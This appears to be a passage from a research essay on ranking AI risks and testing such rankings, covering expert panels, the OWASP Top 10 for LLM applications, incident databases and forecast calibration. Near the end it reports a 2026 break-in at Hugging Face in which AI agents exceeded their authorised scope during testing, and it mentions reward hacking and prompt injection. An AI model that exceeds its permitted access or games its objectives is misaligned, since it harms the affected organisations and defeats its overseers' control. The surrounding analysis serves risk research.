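Interactions between risks are a separate problem. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 50 people and an epidemic would kill 500, but both at once would kill 2,000 because the hospitals couldn't treat the sick. The extra 1,450 deaths don't belong to either risk alone, so anyone listing the risks separately has to leave them out or assign them arbitrarily. Chin applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, in which minor failures combine into a disaster because the parts of a system depend closely on one another.

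Slow harms can also interact. The expert study cites an argument that companies and states depend on people's work and spending, and that strikes and consumer choice limit their power only as long as they do. If AI replaces many workers, unemployment could weaken that limit and increase the concentration of power, although the panel lists unemployment and concentration of power separately. A ranking that puts unemployment low because its direct effects are mild would not account for this indirect effect.

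One response is to classify risks and leave the order to the reader. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort eight kinds of risk into three categories:

| Category | Kinds of risk |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminal use of AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
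| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market; effects on human autonomy |

These categories describe how a harm comes about and don't rank a biological attack above a lost job. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. This suits a document that involved experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, because governments with different values can use the same evidence.

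The report's scope still reflects a choice about which risks deserve attention. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the new one concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel, look at the broader concerns. The new edition therefore doesn't focus on discrimination or environmental harm, and it has no separate section on concentration of power. Their reasons are good, but a minister who reads only this report could easily conclude that the missing risks matter less.

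### What a limited budget requires

The usual reply to these objections is that money and staff are limited, so people rank risks whether or not they write the ranking down. A regulator with ten inspectors that sends none to check hiring software has ranked discrimination by that software below other risks. If it publishes its ranking and its reasons, job applicants can at least object.

The World Internet Conference accepts that limited resources force trade-offs, but it sorts situations by how urgent they are and how far-reaching their consequences could be, instead of ranking whole kinds of risk:

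| Situation | Priority |
|---|---|
| Urgent, with fairly local effects | Contain the harm quickly |
| Slow, with widespread effects | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |
| Urgent, with widespread effects that are hard to reverse | Test before release and keep ways to intervene |
| Less urgent, local and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

The scheme would put a wave of fake invoices and an attack on a national power grid in different rows, even though both involve misuse of AI. It sets no numerical thresholds, and situations are expected to move between rows as AI and safeguards change. A government can use the scheme to choose the kind of response, but it still has to decide how many people to assign to each response.

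For deciding how to divide a budget, a ranking of risks by seriousness is less useful than an estimate of how much harm the next million dollars would prevent in each area. Suppose the first $1 million spent on cybersecurity prevents 30 units of harm and the second prevents 10, while the first $1 million spent on checking hiring software prevents 20. An agency with $2 million prevents 50 units if it splits the money and 40 if it spends everything on cybersecurity, even if cyberattacks are the more serious risk.

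This calculation again assumes a common unit of harm, but many organisations can avoid comparing very different harms. A labour inspectorate that can't spend money on preventing epidemics only needs to compare workplace risks. A finance ministry can't avoid the comparison, so the limited-budget argument is strongest there. The ministry can state its weights and check which priorities stay the same when those weights change. With the scores above, two ministers who give rights 30% and 40% of the weight would both put the cyberattack first.

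## How a hierarchy of AI risks can be tested

A minister who has chosen weights for rights and deaths still needs to know whether the scores being weighted deserve any trust. Five tests can help with that:

1. Do independent raters put the same item in the same place?
2. Does the order survive a reasonable change of scale or weights?
3. Do different methods produce the same order?
4. Do later events fit the order?
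5. Do people who use the order make better decisions than they would without it?

Researchers could test a hierarchy's raters, scales and methods within months, but the hierarchy could pass all three tests and still be wrong. Testing it against events or decisions takes years.

### Do raters agree?

Counting how often two raters agree makes them look better than they are. Suppose two inspectors each label 20 of 100 AI systems as high-risk, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

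κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. Perfect agreement would give 1, and guessing would give 0.

Most of the evidence concerns sorting risks, which is easier than grading them. *Unmitigated?* (2026) used a language model to search large companies' documents for AI risks, and human coders to check a random sample. The coders only had to decide whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, yet agreement (kappa) between pairs of them ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. Agreement between the model and the coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for an extra coder on this question, though it may share the coders' mistakes.

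*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 AI incidents involving children, comes closer to a test of severity. Coders independently classified a random 150 of the incidents. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm, but only moderate on what had failed and on which incidents to flag as worst cases, a judgment on which a hierarchy depends heavily.

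Hierarchies of AI risk are hard to test partly because AI has no standard severity scale. For lack of one, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weighted the severity of incidents with self-driving vehicles by analysts' ratings of their impact on national security, but a crash that kills a pedestrian may matter very little to national security. Road safety researchers use a scale that runs from property damage to death, and the paper recommends validated scales of this kind for AI.

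Nobody appears to have published a test of this sort for any scheme that assigns tiers. appliedAI couldn't classify 40% of its systems under the draft AI Act, but that measures one team's uncertainty rather than agreement between teams. Canada's questionnaire would be easy to test, since researchers could give ten departments the same description of a system and count how many reached Level II. Testing capability thresholds would take more cooperation. OpenAI could give safety staff at another company the evidence behind Astra's Critical rating, but not the rating itself, and ask them to assign a level.

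### Do other scales, weights or methods change the order?

Cox showed that a risk matrix can reverse the order of two risks, and giving catastrophe more weight changes the order of the expert panel's top five. The wording of the severity scale may also affect the ranking. A future survey could measure this effect by giving a random half of the experts the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe and the other half the $10 billion threshold that the researchers dropped.

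The most direct comparison of two methods concerns a narrower list. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten main security risks of applications built on large language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, checked the experts' ranking against incidents. Both help lead the OWASP list, so they had some reason to hope it would do well.

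About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks by importance. Separately, three language models sorted 6,639 incident reports, mostly from public databases of software flaws. A statistical model then corrected for sorting errors and estimated how often each risk occurs.

The two orders barely agree. A version of kappa that penalises large gaps more heavily came to 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance. These are the five largest disagreements:

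| Risk | Rank by experts | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (text that hijacks a model's instructions) | 1 | 12 |
| Persistent memory poisoning (planting false data in a model's memory) | 4 | 16 |
| Exploitation of the interfaces that connect models to tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 |

This doesn't show that the experts are wrong. Companies defend heavily against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. Memory poisoning is too new for many cases to have been recorded. A deepfake video with a false political message could count as misinformation, as weaponised AI or as a way around content filters, so the way cases are classified affects the ranks.

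The sorting was also unreliable for some risks. People who checked the labels found that 93% were correct in the clearest categories and 13% in the worst. When Lambros and Wilson classified 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected, they reproduced only 26% of that group's labels.

The experts scored importance and the incident model estimated frequency, so even perfect sorting wouldn't make the two rankings match. An attack that happens once a year and ruins a company should rank higher by importance than by frequency.

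Lambros and Wilson call the experts' ranking robust because a test of four language models didn't change the result. But the experts' votes don't depend on which model sorts the incidents, so the test provides no evidence that the experts chose the right order. It does support the incident ranking, although three of the four models had already helped to sort the incidents. That ranking closely matched the one from incidents labelled by a person (rank correlation 0.92).

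The final analysis gave the experts' vote a weight of 75% and the incidents 25%. If the ranks are simply averaged with these weights, prompt injection scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 and misinformation scores 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25, so prompt injection, with the lower score, is far ahead. Misinformation overtakes it once incidents get more than about 55% of the weight. The argument for 75% is that the list is meant to express practitioners' consensus and that the incident data are noisy. Those are sensible reasons, but they don't show that 75% gives better predictions than 50%.

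Lambros and Wilson tried two versions of a more complex blend than this average. One version ranked prompt injection first and the other ranked the disclosure of sensitive information first, so they report a tie. They also leave the bottom four risks unordered because the data don't support a ranking among them. The official list, however, numbers all ten. The expert panel's top five risks are only 0.05 points apart, so they would be good candidates for being left unordered too.

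### What incident databases can show

To test a hierarchy against events, someone has to record the events. These are three of the main public collections:

| Collection | Size | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,460 incidents | Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors check them |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Language models sort clusters of news articles |
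| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,498 incidents | Adds severity ratings for ten kinds of harm |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first two counts. The third is calculated from *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which reports 44,940 severity ratings at 30 per incident. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

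The databases are good evidence that a kind of harm happens, and the number of genuine cases on record is a minimum for the true number. The MIT tracker's ten kinds of harm match those on the expert panel's severity scale, so researchers could use it to check whether the risks that the panel rated severe also have the more severe incidents.

The result would depend heavily on which harms become public. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, record it and disclose it, and then the database has to pick up the report, which has to fit its definition of an incident. Suppose a shocking chatbot answer has a 90% chance of passing each filter and an unfair credit score has a 50% chance. The database would record 53% of the chatbot cases (0.9⁶) and 1.6% of the credit cases (0.5⁶). If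 the two harms were equally common, the chatbot cases would appear 34 times as common as the credit cases.

The filters favour sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who can get public attention. The case of the nurse the hiring software rejected will probably never appear, because she doesn't know why she didn't get the job. Reliance on volunteers adds another bias. Of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named contributors, most of whom sent in articles they happened to read.

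The entries aren't equal units either. The OECD monitor groups articles over four days, so one event can become several incidents if newspapers return to it later. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but estimated that the entries covered two cases in 2024 and about 10,000 to 110,000 in 2025. Three of the 2025 entries described broad patterns instead of single cases and probably account for nearly all of the difference.

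Recorded harm can also rise because AI is used more widely. If recorded harm doubles while use grows fourfold, recorded harm per use has halved. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and use separately and track how each changes. A constant reporting bias cancels out when they compare the same harm between one year and another, but not when a ranking compares harms with different biases, such as deepfakes and unfair credit scores.

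Mandatory reports would help, but the laws are narrow. The EU requires reports of serious incidents from companies with high-risk systems and from providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, but it doesn't require anyone to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers and the most serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting rules as of May 2026. Ziosi and colleagues say that the voluntary databases don't work together well, so researchers can't easily fill gaps in one with records from another.

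*RiskNet* (2026) collects AI incidents from the news and gives each one a risk level from the AI Act. These labels are not a fair test of whether high-risk systems cause more harm, because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose before anyone uses it, while someone labelling a news story already knows what harm occurred. A fair test would need the levels that companies assigned before release and the number of systems at each level.

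### Checking the expert panel in 2030

The expert panel's forecasts run until September 2030, and they imply something that people can count. Under business as usual, 18 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six at least 5%. Score each risk 1 if it turns catastrophic and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score of a risk is then its probability, and the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is at least

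18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1.

This holds however the risks are correlated. For example, two catastrophes might each have a 10% chance of happening. If they always happen together, there is a 10% chance of two, for an average of 0.2 catastrophes. If they never happen together, there is a 20% chance of one, and the average is still 0.2.

Correlation between the risks changes how surprising five years without a catastrophe would be. If the 24 risks were independent and had exactly these probabilities, the chance of no catastrophe would be 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 11%. If they were as closely linked as possible, so that the 18 larger risks always occurred together and the six smaller ones occurred only when those did, it would be 90%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence against the panel's estimates if the risks were independent, but almost no evidence if they were this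 closely linked, and the survey can't show which case applies.

The total of 2.1 also needs several corrections:

- **Overlap.** One disaster can count under several of the panel's categories. If every catastrophe counted four times, 2.1 would mean about half a separate event.
- **Different raters.** A different group of experts rated each risk, so the total isn't any single group's forecast, and it adds up whatever exaggerations each group made.
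- **AI welfare.** One of the 24 risks has no usable rating. If it is among the six smaller ones, leaving it out lowers the total to 2.05.
- **New safeguards.** The business-as-usual forecast assumes that nobody adds safeguards specific to AI. OpenAI's measures for Astra arguably broke that assumption already, so the panel could blame a quiet 2030 on better protection.

Better protection would not fully explain an absence of catastrophes, because the panel's forecast with mitigation is high too. The five risks above 10% add up to 0.58, and the other 19 have at least 5% each, so the expected number of catastrophes is still about 1.5. If none of the 24 risks comes anywhere near catastrophe by the end of 2030, the panel's defenders would need to argue that the risks were closely linked, or that the safeguards went well beyond the "pragmatic" ones in the survey.

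Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Some panellists added up ordinary fraud losses over five years, and by that method such losses could add up to two catastrophes without any single disaster. The researchers should publish a scoring rule for the forecasts well before 2030, while nobody knows whom it will favour.

Events will provide even less evidence about the order of the risks than about their total. Suppose the top 12 risks have a 15% chance each and the bottom 12 have an 8% chance each. A catastrophe would then come from the top half about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the ranking were worthless. One or two catastrophes would be too few to show whether the ranking was better than chance.

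### Forecasters as a second opinion

The panel's figures are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, in which people compete or collaborate to estimate the chances of future events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone was 21.5%.

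Different definitions could explain much of the gap. One of the tournaments set its threshold at 800 million deaths, while the panel set its at one million deaths or $100 billion. The higher death toll is about 2.9 tenfold increases above the lower one. The panel's 21.5% would be consistent with the tournaments' upper figure of 0.35% if each tenfold increase in deaths made a disaster about four times less likely. To match the lower figure of 0.01%, each increase would have to make a disaster about 14 times less likely. Neither rate seems absurd, so we can't conclude from the numbers alone that the two groups disagree.

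The panel's researchers also write that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. They cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is weak support, because the question's death threshold is far below the panel's threshold for catastrophe and its loss threshold is twice the panel's.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, could judge the panel, but their record on AI is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the largest tournament on existential risk in 2022, later found that participants had underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more than the specialists.

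That weakens the case for preferring superforecasters on questions about AI, but it doesn't show that their estimates of the risk of catastrophe are too low. Someone can underestimate how soon a model will solve hard mathematics problems and still be right that governments would react before AI killed millions. Neither group has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none has happened on that scale.

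### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their authorised scope, was nowhere near a catastrophe on the panel's scale. But it was the kind of event that some hierarchies had warned about and others had no category for:

| Scheme | Place for agents that exceed their authority | How high |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities | Outside the top five; joint first |
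| OWASP Top 10 | Excessive agency | Middle group, below the top two |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Cybersecurity safeguards against a model acting on its own | Required from High, one level below the top |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control; cyber offence | Tiers required, with no order among the four named risks |
| China's draft standard | Depends on the application | Depends on the application |
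| EU AI Act levels, Canada's questionnaire, SaferAI's nine models | None | None |

The panel's list covered the event fairly well. Its definition of misalignment mentions reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. Its weapons and cyberattacks category fits less well, because it covers attacks by people using AI. But a match is easy to find among 24 broad categories, so it is more useful to check whether the list ranked the event high enough for someone to prepare.

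By that standard, OpenAI's framework has the most awkward result, because it included the danger and required protection against it, yet the break-in still happened. The failure therefore seems to lie more in the safeguards, or in how OpenAI applied them, than in how the framework ranked the risks. The Code of Practice also named the right risks, but it allows lighter checks during testing, when the agents broke out.

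Schemes that changed afterwards shouldn't get credit for foresight. OWASP moved excessive agency up in the list it published in August, and China's standards committee released a framework with an appendix on AI agents in September. Lambros and Wilson finished their analysis before OWASP's list came out, but that doesn't show whether the practitioners voted before July.

The break-in also doesn't confirm anyone's probability. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of such an event in 2026 at 10% and another at 1%, and an observer trusted them equally. After the event, the observer should give the first forecaster's model a 91% chance of being the better one, because 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91. That is a large shift, but it doesn't refute the second forecaster, since events with a 1% chance do happen. If no such event had happened that year, the first forecaster's share would have fallen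 only from 50% to 48%. One year's outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

To check a probability of 10%, researchers need to collect many forecasts of about 10% and see whether roughly one in ten comes true. This is feasible for small incidents. For example, a developer could forecast before each test how likely its agents are to leave their permitted area, then publish the results. If it forecast 10% for each of 200 tests, about 20 escapes would support the forecasts and 60 would discredit them. This method can't work for loss of control on a catastrophic scale, because it would require risking a catastrophe many times.

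### Do decisions improve?

Whether a hierarchy is useful has to be tested separately from whether its order is correct, and none of the schemes appears to have been tested this way. A regulator with a correct order can still make bad decisions if it spends its whole budget on the top risk and ignores cheap remedies for the tenth. Even a mediocre order can do some good by leading a company to examine a danger it had overlooked.

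Mengesha and colleagues asked 19 people in industry how hard it is to know which AI risks have the greatest impact. Ten called it easy and six called it hard. The survey didn't check whether the ten were right, or whether any hierarchy had helped them.

Developers' thresholds affect decisions. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities after rating the model Critical. But nobody can observe how OpenAI would have released Astra without the rating, and there are too few rated models to compare those just above a threshold with those just below it.

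Regulators could run a much better test, because they make many similar decisions. Suppose a labour inspectorate can visit 200 employers that use hiring software. It sends inspectors to the 100 at the top of its risk ranking and to 100 picked at random from all employers. If they find serious bias at 30 of the top-ranked employers and 12 of the random ones, the ranking is helping inspectors find problems. If they find it at 13 and 12, the inspectorate should change the ranking or drop it. If the ranking works, the random visits will find fewer problems than visits to top-ranked employers would, but they are the only way to discover problems that the ranking misses.

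Companies could do something similar with their own records. Ziosi and colleagues point out that an international standard on risk assessment already calls for comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones. Before a release, a developer could write down how many cases of serious misuse it expects and which kind it thinks will be most common. A year later, an outside auditor could compare these predictions with what the company found, and check whether it had spent its safeguards money on the right risks.
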